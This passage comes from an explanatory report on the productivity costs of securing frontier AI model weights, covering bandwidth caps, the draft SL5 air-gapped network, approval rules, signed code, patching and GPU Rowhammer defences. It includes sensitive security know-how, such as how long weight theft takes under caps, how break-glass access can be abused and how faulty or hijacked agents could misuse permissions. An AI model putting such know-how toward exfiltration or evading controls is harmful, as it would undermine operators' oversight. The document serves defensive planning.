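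Redwood Research also suggests regularly reordering the model's internal units without changing its answers. Pieces of the weights copied on different days would then not fit together unless the thief worked out each new order.

### Research needs less data to leave than a public service

People read slowly, so a cap barely affects researchers who only look at results. If 500 researchers each read 6 tokens per second without a break, they would need 12 kB per second, about a fifth of the cap. AI agents read much faster. If each researcher ran 20 agents outside the boundary and each agent received 50 tokens per second from the model, the total would be 2 MB per second, or 32 times the cap.

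Some research also requires exporting far more data than text outputs contain. To study how a model works, researchers may record its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token. A model with 100 layers and 10,000 two-byte numbers per layer produces 2 MB of activations per token, which would take 32 seconds to leave the cluster under the cap.

Both kinds of work are practical if they stay inside the boundary. Redwood Research proposes an intermediate data centre next to the one with the weights, where approved researchers can use the model heavily while a second limit controls what leaves the site. The SL5 draft keeps interpretability research, fine-tuning and any other work that needs the weights inside the boundary. It also suggests that the strong model send out only high-level experiment plans, which less capable models would carry out elsewhere. The operator then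 has to put enough GPUs, storage and software inside, and can't easily lend that hardware to other users.

A public service has to send most of its output out of the cluster. The 1,000-server service would send 24 MB of plain text per second, and a cap high enough for that traffic would let 2 TB out in 23 hours. Lossless compression would extend this to about 21 days, still far short of a year.

Redwood Research was more hopeful when it proposed upload limits in 2024. It argued that a developer expecting to generate vastly more text than it trained on would do better to spend more on training, which should keep total output within a few orders of magnitude of the model's size. It estimated a 25% chance, roughly, that upload limits could rule out theft over the network fairly cheaply, and about a 60% chance that they would be a useful defence. These were one researcher's guesses, and how well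 the limits would work for a particular developer depends on usage figures that only the developer has.

A developer could also keep its best model internal and serve a weaker one to the public. This gives up the best model's revenue and usefulness to the public, a loss that GPU throughput doesn't measure. An outbound bandwidth cap would also protect the weaker model poorly, because a popular small model produces a lot of text relative to its size.

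### The draft SL5 network

Version 0.1 of the SL5 standard, from March 2026, assumes that the developer uses its best models mainly inside the company. The standard's primary use case is a laboratory close to fully automating AI research. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, wrote it with input from AI laboratories, data-centre operators and government specialists.

The draft describes an air-gapped network, meaning one with no connection to outside networks, which can cover several data centres and offices. Inside it are weight enclaves, isolated zones that hold the most sensitive weights and every system that uses them directly. The draft also has rules on code approval and two-person access. Its network requirements affect work as follows:

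| Requirement | Work that becomes slower or impossible |
|---|---|
| No connection to outside networks | The public can't use models on the network. Staff can't download software or data on demand, and outside data has to wait for automated screening and human review. |
| Each weight enclave in one building, with no direct network link to another enclave | A job can't exchange data directly between GPUs in two enclaves. |
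| A hardware limit on data leaving each enclave | Agents, logging and analysis that need large volumes of output have to move inside. |
| Encrypted physical media for transfers above that limit | Copying weights or checkpoints to another enclave takes hours or days. |
| Two encryptors in series on links between sites | Traffic moves no faster than the slower encryptor allows, and the link stops if either one fails. |
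| Encrypted links between accelerators | Training steps and multi-GPU inference take longer. |

The Task Force has not published measurements of any of these losses. It also does not specify how large the bandwidth limit should be, and it accepts that operators will need other controls if a model's necessary outputs are not much smaller than its weights.

The two encryptors have to come from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one company's product doesn't expose the traffic. If each were available 99.9% of the time and they failed independently, the link would be down for about 17.5 hours a year, compared with 8.8 hours with one encryptor. A backup link would reduce the downtime but would need its own pair of encryptors. The draft lists backup arrangements among its open questions.

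The closest guide to the overhead of encrypted accelerator links is the slowdown that Asad and Grunseid measured when training on one server, but their hardware would not meet the draft standard. The draft requires the accelerator itself to control who can read its memory, whereas NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely partly on the server's CPU. The draft also requires protection against physical tampering. Operators can't measure the full overhead until chips that meet the standard exist, and the Task Force doesn't know whether those chips will arrive in time.

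### Moving data by hand and training across sites

Physical media can carry a lot of data, but all of it arrives late:

**average speed = data carried ÷ (time to write + travel + check + read)**

A case of drives that delivers 1,000 TB in 24 hours averages 11.6 GB per second, about 180,000 times the cap in the example. Shipping drives is adequate for moving a finished model from a training site to another enclave. The drives can also carry weights out of the building, so staff have to guard them throughout the journey.

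Ordinary training can't work at this pace, because GPUs combine their gradients at every step. If a step takes 10 seconds, a site completes 8,640 steps a day, while two sites that waited for a courier after every step would complete one a day.

The sites could instead train separately for a day and then merge their results. The draft mentions daily exchanges of gradients by courier as a speculative option for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. During the day, each site would update its own copy of the model without seeing the other's progress, and the copies would drift apart. Some of the work might be lost when they merge:

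**speed compared with one site = number of sites × share of each site's progress that survives merging**

Under this arrangement, two equal sites would train faster than one only if more than half of each site's progress is kept. If 70% is kept, they would train 1.4 times as fast as one site, and 30% of their combined work would be wasted. The draft gives no evidence of what the real share would be, and warns that training across sites may be infeasible.

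Restricting each run to one enclave avoids the merging loss but slows the largest runs. A developer with three equal sites could use only a third of its GPUs for its biggest model, so that run would take about three times as long. The other two sites could still work on smaller models or experiments, so the total loss might be modest despite the severe delay to the most important project.

The rule may change. The Task Force lists it as an open question whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against the most capable states, even with several encryptors in series. If such a link can be secured, enclaves might be able to exchange training data over a network, and the developer would face the ordinary limits of long-distance links plus any slowdown from the encryptors.

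### What Anthropic has put into practice

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has deployed a much weaker version of these controls. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the environments that hold its model weights. They were part of ASL-3, a set of protections aimed at criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not at state attackers who specifically target the company.

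Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would struggle to remove the weights before someone noticed, which is a different goal from the year-long delay in the example. Unusual bandwidth use would also alert security staff, who could then block the traffic. Anthropic reported that introducing the limits had already forced it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which improved detection and response.

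The limits remained in place in 2026. In a February risk report, Anthropic listed them first among ten notable controls and claimed only that they make stealing multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. The August report listed them again, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. Anthropic has not published the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. It also has not published any effect they have on throughput or staff time.

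In 2025, Anthropic also said that it might eventually have to move its weights to air-gapped networks. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a plan to build a very small imitation of a highly secure research environment, with isolated networks and a few limited remote connections, and study how it affects productivity. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that, after early discussions, it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

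By October, Anthropic had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to measure lost productivity. It had not added matching physical security, so the tests would not measure delays from searches, escorts and restricted rooms. Anthropic said it planned to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future", but gave no productivity figures.

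## Privileged access and approval rules

Even with isolated networks and bandwidth caps, people still have to repair the machines, and an administrator who can repair a server can often copy what is on it. Operators therefore limit privileged access, which is permission to administer systems or touch protected assets such as model weights. These limits use almost no computing power, but they make staff wait, and if a large training job has stopped, thousands of GPUs sit idle in the meantime. With good automation, the loss of GPU time is probably well below 1%. Research may slow down much more, although the evidence for that is mostly press reports and expert opinion.

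### Repairing a stopped training job

Suppose a training job stops at night, the automatic restart fails, and an engineer has to log in to the faulty server. On a cluster with strict rules, the engineer goes through six controls. The delays in this table are invented.

| Control | What happens | Added delay | Who or what waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware key | The engineer proves their identity with a small cryptographic device, so a thief can't log in with a password alone. | 1 minute | The engineer and the GPUs |
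| Jump host | The engineer connects through a hardened server that every administrator has to use. | 1 minute | The engineer and the GPUs |
| Temporary permission | The engineer asks for rights to one server and cites the fault report. | 3 minutes | The engineer and the GPUs |
| Second approver | A colleague reads the request and approves it. | 10 minutes | The engineer and the GPUs, while the colleague's own work stops |
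| Recorded session | The engineer repairs the server while the system records every command. | None | The GPUs wait for the repair, as they would without the recording |
| Expiry | The extra rights end automatically. | None, or 13 minutes if the repair overruns | The engineer and the GPUs, if the engineer has to ask again |

The total is 15 minutes, and two-thirds of it is the wait for a colleague.

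Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include "just-in-time privileged access" in the third of their five security levels for research ideas. This is permission given for a short time, for a defined task and for a stated reason, such as a fault report. At the same level, staff do routine work from ordinary accounts and switch to a privileged one only when a task needs it. The fourth level adds two-person or team-based access to the most sensitive ideas.

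How long a permission lasts affects both security and delay. If permissions last an hour, a three-hour repair takes three requests, and the two renewals add 26 minutes in the example. The engineer could avoid some of this delay by asking for a renewal before the permission expires. A four-hour permission needs no renewal, but an intruder who takes over the engineer's session has longer to use the permission.

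### Calculating the cost of waiting

The cost in staff time is:

**staff cost = requests × delay × share of the delay in which no other work gets done**

In a hypothetical company, 200 engineers each make three requests a day, wait 15 minutes each time, and get nothing else done for 40% of the wait. Together they lose 600 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 60 hours a day, or the work of seven or eight people. If each review takes two minutes, approvers spend another 20 hours a day.

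The cost in GPU time is:

**GPU cost = failures needing human access × added delay × GPUs stalled**

Meta's Llama 3 training run, though now old, provides real failure counts for this formula. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs (16,384 in the calculation here). If a tenth of them had needed human access, and the access rules had added 15 minutes each time (both figures are assumptions), the job would have stopped for another 10.5 hours, or 0.8% of the 54 days, and lost about 172,000 GPU-hours.

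A tenth is probably too high. Meta reported that only three interruptions needed significant manual intervention, and automation handled the rest. The result depends heavily on that share:

| Interruptions that need human access | Extra time stopped | Share of the run lost | GPU-hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, the number that needed significant intervention | 0.75 hours | 0.06% | 12,000 |
| A tenth (assumed) | 10.5 hours | 0.8% | 172,000 |
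| All 419 | 105 hours | 8.1% | 1.7 million |

For comparison, Meta's throughput varied by 1 to 2% over the day because the GPUs ran slower in the midday heat.

Other developers have relied much more on people to restart jobs. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) found that developers usually restarted interrupted jobs by hand because their training software couldn't recover automatically. The team that trained the Salamandra family of language models also had to submit a new job after every error (*Salamandra Technical Report*, 2025). Submitting a job normally takes only an ordinary account, so access rules needn't delay it. But if an operator required approval for each restart, every failure would mean waiting for approval, as in the last row of the table. The Salamandra team notes that the Slurm scheduler can queue a follow-up job in advance, which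 would avoid most of these waits.

The same approval delay wastes far more GPU time on a bigger job. *TrainMover* (2024) gives an average time between failures of 7.9 hours for a job on 1,024 GPUs and 2.7 hours for Llama 3. The Llama 3 job failed about three times as often, and each failure stalled 16 times as many GPUs. If the same share of failures needed human access, a fixed approval delay would waste nearly 50 times as many GPU-hours per day on the Llama 3 job.

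Spare servers let a training job resume before the faulty server is repaired. If software swaps in a spare and restarts training, only eight GPUs are out of use while the engineer waits for approval. A 15-minute delay then wastes 2 GPU-hours instead of about 4,100.

*TrainMover* notes that some faults slow a job without stopping it, and that the job may stay slow until an operator steps in. The cost of an approval delay is then the GPU cost for that period multiplied by the share of throughput lost. If a fault cuts throughput by 35%, a 15-minute approval delay loses about as much work as a five-minute stop.

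### Emergency access

Waiting for a second approver wastes the most GPU time when nobody answers. If finding one at night takes an hour, a stalled job on 16,384 GPUs loses 16,384 GPU-hours. The system that grants permissions can also fail, which may lock out the people who need to repair it.

Many operators therefore keep an emergency route, often called break-glass access, that an engineer can use without prior approval. Using it alerts the security team. Staff review the recording afterwards and replace any passwords or keys the engineer used.

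Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the company's system for running AI models on users' private data, explains why emergency access is risky. Operators can control who opens an emergency session, but it is very hard to limit what that person does once inside. An administrator who backs up a failing server may accidentally copy users' data. Criminals also try to steal administrators' credentials because those credentials give access to so much. An attacker who has them might cause an outage to make an emergency login look normal.

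Official advice on exceptions differs. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires two people to authorise sensitive operations, and at least one of them must hold the highest clearance if the operation involves weights. It also repeats NIST's advice to consider the risks of this rule when public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response. A stalled training run would not normally be such a case. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow no exceptions to the strict operational rules at their highest level, even when systems are down.

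Having more people who can approve a request reduces the need for exceptions. Threshold cryptography, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend from the third level, splits a secret key into shares and requires a minimum number of shares to use it. Suppose each shareholder has an 80% chance of answering within ten minutes, independently of the others. If the key has two shares and needs both, staff can use it within ten minutes 64% of the time. If it has five shares and needs any two, that rises to 99.3%. No single person can use the key in either case, but five shares give a thief more pairs of people to target.

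An operator can also separate the right to repair a server from the right to read its contents. An emergency account might let an engineer restart machines and replace faulty ones but not access the key that decrypts the weights. The repaired server would then obtain the key through attestation, without giving it to the engineer.

### Signed code and servers without a shell

The strictest designs remove the tools an engineer would use in an emergency session. The SL5 draft bans weight enclaves from running interactive coding environments, in which a researcher types code and runs it immediately. Staff have to test all code and sign it cryptographically before it enters an enclave, and the accelerators have to check the signature before running it.

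This slows down work that proceeds by trial and error:

**time to find a fix = attempts × (time per test + time for approval and signing)**

Suppose an engineer needs six attempts to fix a problem and each test takes 10 minutes. The fix takes one hour, or 13 hours if approval and signing add two hours to each attempt. These figures are invented, and the SL5 Task Force has not specified how long approval should take.

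The rule also covers the small compiled programs that carry out individual calculations on an accelerator. AI software often compiles them while a job is running, so developers would have to prepare and sign every version in advance. Even if every program were signed, an attacker could run them in an order that leaks data. The draft suggests that firmware could enforce an approved order. Alternatively, developers could combine many small operations into larger programs and verify that those can't leak data. Either method would slow down experiments with new ideas.

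To limit the delays, the draft lets researchers run code that has not passed a full human review, but only on the parts of the isolated network outside the weight enclaves. They would still have to go through the slow process to fix bugs that appear only with the real weights.

Physical repairs also need more people. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present in the secure area, and one of them must escort any visitor without that clearance. A one-hour visit by a supplier's technician could therefore take two hours of cleared staff time.

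Apple's Private Cloud Compute goes further by removing privileged access to running servers. Apple left out interactive debugging, general-purpose logging and remote shells, which let an administrator type commands on a distant machine. The servers run only code that Apple has signed, and nobody can load more while they are running. Apple's staff cannot bypass these limits, even during an outage.

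Apple has to add every new software version, including an urgent fix, to a public log before its servers can use it for real requests, because users' devices send data only to servers whose software appears in the log. Each restart makes the data on a server's storage volume unreadable, which protects users but destroys any evidence of a fault that staff have not exported.

Apple first built Private Cloud Compute on its own chips. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, from June 2026, announced an extension to NVIDIA GPUs in Google's cloud, with the full protections phased in over a summer preview. The extension keeps the ban on privileged access to running servers, which shows that a large company considers the design practical for serving models on ordinary data-centre GPUs. Neither announcement gives figures for longer outages or extra staff time. A service that runs finished models also needs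 far fewer code changes than a research cluster.

### Diagnosing faults without a shell

Engineers who can't open a shell on a server to investigate a fault must rely on the evidence its software was already set up to collect. Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers, for example, export only logs and measurements that Apple has defined and reviewed in advance. According to SecurityWeek, Apple has published the source code of the program that filters these logs to prevent accidental leaks.

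Meta's tools for Llama 3 show how much automatic records can reveal, although the company did not build them to replace a shell:

1. A "flight recorder" on the cluster keeps a rolling record of each collective operation, including how long it took and what the program was doing.
2. If an operation stops responding, a timer runs out and the software saves the record automatically.
3. The communication library also saves a list of which data transfers had finished and which had not, which helps engineers find the GPU or link that failed.
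4. For jobs that are slow but still running, another tool ranks the most suspicious exchanges. Engineers usually found the slow machine after checking a few of them.

Meta's engineers could also switch on more detailed tracing during a run without restarting the job or releasing new code. Under strict rules, an operator would have to approve those tracing options in advance and check that the records contain no sensitive data. Confidential computing makes diagnosis harder still because it disables many of the usual profiling tools.

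This approach works poorly for unfamiliar faults that the existing records don't explain. Engineers then have to write a new measurement, test and sign the code, install it, and wait for the fault to happen again. If approval takes two hours and the fault appears once a day, waiting for the next failure adds more delay than the approval. Operators can sometimes avoid both delays by moving the suspect server to a test area with no weights or customer data, where engineers can use a shell. This works for a broken network card, but not for a fault that appears only when thousands of GPUs run together.

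### Restricting research information

Access rules can also limit who may discuss a project. In July 2025, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had introduced stricter information controls and staff vetting. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* described a policy called "information tenting" that let only staff formally admitted to a project see or discuss it. City AM reported that the policy had frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

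Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reported that some staff found the early restrictions almost impossible to work with. It quoted an unnamed person who had told the Financial Times, "You either had everything or nothing." OpenAI later refined the policy. SiliconANGLE and Maginative both relied on the Financial Times, and City AM's account is so similar that it may have too, so the three articles should count as roughly one source. None measured how much the work slowed.

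If the only choices are full access and none, a researcher who needs one result must either go without it or get access to the whole project. Narrower permissions would help, but someone has to define and maintain them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out how these restrictions, which they call compartments, tighten from one security level to the next:

| Level | How the organisation separates research information | Likely effect on work |
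|---|---|---|
| 2 | Managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it | Little, according to the report |
| 3 | Each compartment has a code name, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement | Noticeable limits on flexibility |
| 4 | Encryption and the operating system keep compartments apart, even from privileged users in other compartments | Staff can no longer debug across compartments, and may not use AI coding assistants that run elsewhere |
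| 5 | Nobody may belong to a top compartment and any other | Researchers can't combine ideas from both |

They acknowledge that the last rule is especially difficult for AI research, which often depends on combining ideas from several areas. Compartments could also waste GPU time. If two teams can't share results, one may repeat an experiment that the other already knows has failed. If 5% of a cluster's work were repetition of this kind, to use an invented figure, that work would be wasted even though every GPU looked busy. An operator would struggle to measure the real percentage because few people could see both experiments.

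The RAND report is based on literature and expert judgement, not on measurements of research speed. The experts at its workshop largely agreed that strict measures would greatly reduce productivity, but disagreed about whether the added security was worth it. Only one of the 20 participants listed AI research as an area of expertise, so the panel was better qualified to judge attacks and defences than to estimate how much a research team would slow down.

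None of these sources measured how long approvals took or how often staff avoided them, for instance by sharing an account or keeping permissions they no longer needed. An operator can measure approval delays from its own records by comparing the times when staff request access, receive approval and resume work. Workarounds are harder to count, but a rise in emergency logins, or in requests for much broader access than a task needs, may be a sign that the normal process is too slow.

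### When AI agents make most of the requests

Human approvers can review only a limited number of requests an hour. Suppose the 200 engineers in the earlier example each run ten AI agents, and each agent makes two requests an hour. Approvers would receive 4,000 requests an hour. At two minutes per review, the company would need at least 134 people reviewing requests at all times.

Delays become serious well before the approvers run out of time. If requests arrive at random and review times vary widely, the average wait for a single approver is:

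**average wait = review time × share of time busy ÷ (1 − share of time busy)**

| Requests per hour for one approver | Share of time busy | Average wait before a two-minute review |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 18 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 58 minutes |
| 30 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

An agent waiting for approval may be able to do other work, as a person can, but any GPUs reserved for its experiment sit idle. Approvers under pressure may also stop reading the requests. Six people could handle all 4,000 requests if they spent five seconds on each, but they would catch very little.

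The alternative is to approve types of action in advance. An agent might have permission to read certain logs, take a faulty server out of service and restart one named job from its last checkpoint up to three times an hour. It would still need a person's approval to open a shell, change security settings or read weights. If rules like these covered 99% of requests, 40 an hour would remain, which two approvers could handle. In a simpler example, Meta's software restarted the Llama 3 job after most failures without waiting for anyone.

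Permissions granted in advance have to be narrow because agents can use them thousands of times before anyone notices a mistake. A broad right to restart jobs, for example, would let a faulty or hijacked agent interrupt every training run on the cluster. Actions that are harmless individually can also cause harm in combination. An agent allowed to read logs and send messages could leak the logs, so the operator has to check combinations of permissions and limit how much data an agent can move in total.

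Agents can also undermine compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may reveal restricted work to people not authorised to see it. To prevent this, an agent should have no more access than the person it works for, but this limit makes it less useful for finding connections between projects.

The SL5 draft lets AI models write and run experiments without full human review, but only on confined machines with limited privileges, outside the weight enclaves. Most experiments therefore avoid the approval queue, and people check the boundary around those machines and the few requests to cross it.

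## Patching, wiping, monitoring and memory protection

Access rules make staff wait, but patching and wiping take servers out of service. Monitoring and memory protection use some of each server's capacity while it runs. A well-planned patching routine can take less than 1% of a cluster's time, and so can wiping if tenants stay for weeks. The losses are much larger when tenants change every hour or when a big job has to stop repeatedly.

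### Taking a server out to patch it

An update to a GPU driver or to firmware usually takes four steps:

1. The scheduler stops sending jobs to the server and waits for the current ones to finish or save their progress. This is called draining.
2. The operator installs the update and restarts the server.
3. Tests check that the GPUs, memory and network links still run at full speed.
4. The scheduler puts the server back into use.

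The loss is:

**share of time lost = hours out per update × updates per year ÷ 8,760**

*Cost-aware Duration Prediction for Software Upgrades in Datacenters* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2022) examines millions of updates at Meta. Firmware and operating-system updates typically took one to two hours, while updates to the kernel, the core of the operating system, often took less than 30 minutes. These figures cover Meta's general fleet, so update times for GPU servers may differ.

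Suppose an operator updates a server every month, and each update takes two hours plus another hour for draining and testing. The server loses 3 × 12 ÷ 8,760, or 0.41%, of its hours each year. Draining can easily take longer. If one GPU's job has 12 hours left and the operator lets it finish, the server's other seven GPUs sit idle while they wait. The average GPU then loses 13.5 hours per update, or 1.8% of the year.

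Time reserved for updates also goes to waste. Meta used to schedule every update as if it would take as long as the slowest ones. Across 16 data centres, servers were updating for only 20 to 40% of the reserved time on average. When Ding and colleagues predicted each update's length instead, Meta completed 41% more updates.

### Updating servers that share one job

If a job spans 1,000 servers, taking one offline stops all 1,000, because every collective operation needs all the GPUs. Guo and Tomlinson warn that one failed server can halt a training run that has been going for weeks.

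Planned updates disrupt jobs less than failures do, because a job can save a checkpoint just before a planned stop and lose almost no finished work.

As with repairs, a job can resume on spare servers while the operator updates the ones it was using. Meta (2024) calls its version "maintenance trains". A small group of servers leaves service, receives every update that is due and returns before the next group leaves. Larger groups require more spares but interrupt jobs less often.

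In this hypothetical example, a job runs on 1,000 servers, all of which must be updated within 45 days. Swapping out servers to update them stops the job for six minutes each time, while updating all of them at once stops it for three hours.

| Servers updated at a time | Times the job stops | Job time lost | Spares, as a share of the job's servers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
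| 10 | 100 | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| 50 | 20 | 0.2% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| All 1,000 | 1 | 0.3% | None | 0.3% |

A cluster that runs one huge job wastes the least computing time if all its servers are updated in a single planned stop. But a faulty update would then hit every server at once, so the operator should try it on a few servers first. A service that has to answer users day and night can't stop completely. Meta considers whole-cluster updates practical in smaller environments, but too risky and unmanageable in its own, where it updates more than 50 different components.

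The table probably overstates the loss from spares, because they can run interruptible jobs between swaps and a large cluster needs some spares anyway to replace broken servers. Hoffman and Smith point out in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* (2026) that with more than 10,000 GPUs, a failure rate of 0.01% guarantees a failure every day.

Rolling updates can also leave the servers in one job running different software. Meta keeps the parts closest to the job, such as NVIDIA's CUDA library, identical on all of them, and lets lower-level components differ for a while. Its system automatically withdraws an update that keeps failing, and rolling updates stop if the spare servers run out.

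### The risk of waiting

Delaying an update avoids an interruption but leaves known flaws open. NVIDIA released driver fixes at least three times in 2026:

- In May, it fixed 14 flaws, the worst of which scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*.
- In September, it disclosed 114 flaws in its drivers and its software for sharing GPUs between virtual machines, as Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reported. The worst was in the GPU-sharing software and scored 9.9, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026).
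- On 7 December, it disclosed another flaw that scored 8.8. Schock (2026), in *NVIDIA-Linux-Treiber*, explains that a user without administrator rights could alter memory that the GPU driver shares with the host and is supposed to keep read-only.

An attacker must be able to run a program on the machine to exploit the May or December flaw. Any tenant who runs their own code on a shared cluster can do that, but only an insider or an intruder can on an isolated cluster with a single trusted tenant, so delaying the patch is less risky there. A forum post titled *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)* asks NVIDIA whether a financial customer's GPU servers need the May fix even though they are air-gapped.

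NHN Cloud runs South Korea's National AI Data Center, which serves about 200 institutions and companies. On 6 December 2026, it disclosed that an attacker had used a flaw in NVIDIA's GPU drivers to break into a container. *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the attacker then reached the hypervisors, the software that keeps customers' virtual machines apart. The first attempt came on 29 November. NHN Cloud found that some customers' servers had communicated with outside addresses, but it had not confirmed any leak of personal data.

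The breach doesn't prove that NHN Cloud was slow to patch. The company had not named the flaw or the driver version (KBY Technologies, *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach*, 2026), and nobody outside the company knew whether the September fixes covered the flaw (ThreatRoundup, *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor*, 2026).

Meta's targets for routine updates across its whole fleet are 45 days for a new operating system and 90 days for new firmware (Leonhardi, Kalyvianaki and colleagues, *PIMS*, 2026). An urgent driver fix spread evenly over 45 days would leave 78% of servers still vulnerable after 10 days.

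Meta can run emergency trains when a fix can't wait. In the example above, updating ten servers at a time without a break would take 12.5 days at three hours per group. Stopping the whole job to update every server at once would take three hours and lose 24,000 GPU-hours, assuming eight GPUs per server.

### Cleaning a server between tenants

When a server passes to a new tenant, the operator has to remove the old tenant's data and anything harmful they left behind. The times in this table are assumptions, except for the time to reinstall firmware, which comes from measurements by Ding and colleagues.

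| What may remain | Faster method | Time | Slower method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data in GPU memory and caches | Overwrite the memory and reset the GPU | 1 minute | – | – |
| Data in 2 TB of main memory | Overwrite it at 100 GB per second | 20 seconds | – | – |
| Files on local disks | Delete the key that decrypts the disk | Seconds | Overwrite each 15 TB disk at 5 GB per second | 50 minutes |
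| Altered firmware | Compare it with approved versions | 2 minutes | Reinstall it | 1 to 2 hours |
| Programs, settings and passwords | Install a fresh system and restart | 15 minutes | – | – |

Including 10 minutes of testing, the faster wiping methods take just under half an hour and the slower ones more than two hours. Deleting the encryption key wipes a disk only if the disk was encrypted from the start.

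Checking firmware is much faster than reinstalling it, but tampered firmware could produce a false report unless the check uses hardware attestation. Attestation can take only seconds, but a full cleaning must also cover the disks, network cards and management controller.

The loss depends on how often tenants change:

**share of time lost = cleaning time ÷ total time per tenant, including cleaning**

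| Total time per tenant | Share lost to a 30-minute clean |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 8 hours | 6.3% |
| 1 day | 2.1% |
| 7 days | 0.3% |
| 30 days | 0.07% |

An operator can reduce the loss by running each tenant's jobs together and cleaning only when the tenant changes. Suppose cleaning takes half an hour and two tenants each submit a stream of one-hour jobs to the same server. If their jobs alternate, the server must be cleaned after every job and completes 16 a day. If each tenant has the server for half the day, it needs only two cleans and completes 23. Some jobs then wait up to 12 hours for their tenant's turn.

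Keeping a few cleaned servers ready lets new tenants start immediately, but it doesn't reduce the time lost to cleaning, because previous tenants' servers still need cleaning. The spare servers also sit idle until a tenant arrives.

### Error-correcting memory

Memory stores each bit as a small electric charge. If a program accesses some parts of memory often enough, nearby charges can leak and change a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse. Rowhammer is an attack that causes these errors deliberately.

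Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, demonstrated the first such attack on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000. They produced eight errors in the parts of memory they tested. A single error in the wrong place cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to below 0.5%.

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra check bits with the data. The type on the A6000 can correct one wrong bit in a small block and detect two, and it would have stopped the 2025 attack. The card keeps its check bits in ordinary memory, so turning ECC on has a measurable cost:

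| Effect of ECC on the A6000 | Measured loss |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 6.5%, or about 3 GB of 48 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | Up to 12% |
| Speed of machine-learning programs | 3 to 10% |

Losing memory to ECC matters most for a model that barely fits on one card, because it may then need a second. *GPUBreach* (2026) reports that two cloud providers left ECC off by default on the A6000 and the smaller A4000, and attributes this to the loss of speed and memory.

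ECC is no longer enough on the A6000. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that caused far more errors than earlier ones, including some that ECC couldn't correct. With ECC on, it caused about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each one makes the GPU unusable until someone resets it or restarts the server, which can take up to 20 minutes in a cloud. A persistent attacker could therefore keep the card out of service for up to a quarter of the time. The researchers also gained full control of the host computer.

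NVIDIA now recommends combining ECC with the IOMMU, which limits the memory a GPU can reach. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, passed on this advice and warned that a driver update alone doesn't solve the problem. NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or greatly limit the takeover of the host. But Lin and colleagues report one version of the attack that worked with both protections on, so the combination may not be enough.

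These results apply to workstation cards with GDDR6 memory. The 2026 study also found errors on the A4000, A4500 and A5000, but none on the cards it tested with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type used in most large AI clusters. The 2025 study found none on the A100, which also uses HBM.

The A100, H100 and B100 have error correction (ECC) built into the memory chips and on by default, so using it takes no extra speed from the operator, and the A6000's losses don't apply to these GPUs. Built-in correction can hide small errors from researchers, and it could still miss errors in several bits at once. NVIDIA advises operators to check that system-level ECC is also on, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

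The risk also depends on how tenants share a GPU. In the 2025 study, the attacker and victim shared one card through time-slicing. MIG and confidential computing would have prevented that attack, because they keep different tenants' data in separate sections of memory.

### Monitoring without slowing the job

Operators can look for Rowhammer attacks by watching for a sudden rise in corrected memory errors. Reading an error counter takes almost no work, though Lin and colleagues found that the A6000's counter became unreliable after a few thousand errors. Most security monitoring takes more work, because a program on each server, called an agent, records which programs start, which files they open and which machines they contact, then sends the records to a central store.

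If each agent used one of a server's 128 processor cores and sent 1 MB of records per second (invented figures), it would take up 0.8% of the processor's capacity and 0.002% of a 400 Gb/s network link. Storage is a bigger burden. A thousand servers would produce 86 TB of records a day, or almost 8,000 TB if the operator kept them for 90 days. Filtering out routine events on each server saves storage but uses more of its processor.

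A monitoring agent may not slow the GPUs at all if it uses a spare core, but if it interrupts a core that is preparing work for the GPUs, they have to wait. The CPU-only jobs on Alibaba's GPU servers seem to delay GPUs this way, but a monitoring agent should need far fewer cores, so it probably slows an average server much less.

On a synchronised job, even a tiny delay can matter. Meta describes servers that are only "a bit slower" as extremely damaging, because the other servers have to wait for them. If an agent delays a server in a share *p* of training steps, and the job has *n* servers that are delayed independently, then:

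**share of steps delayed = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

Suppose each step takes one second, and once a minute the agent runs a scan that holds up its server for 20 milliseconds. Any one server is delayed in a sixtieth of the steps:

| Servers in the job | Steps delayed | Average increase in step time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 0.03% |
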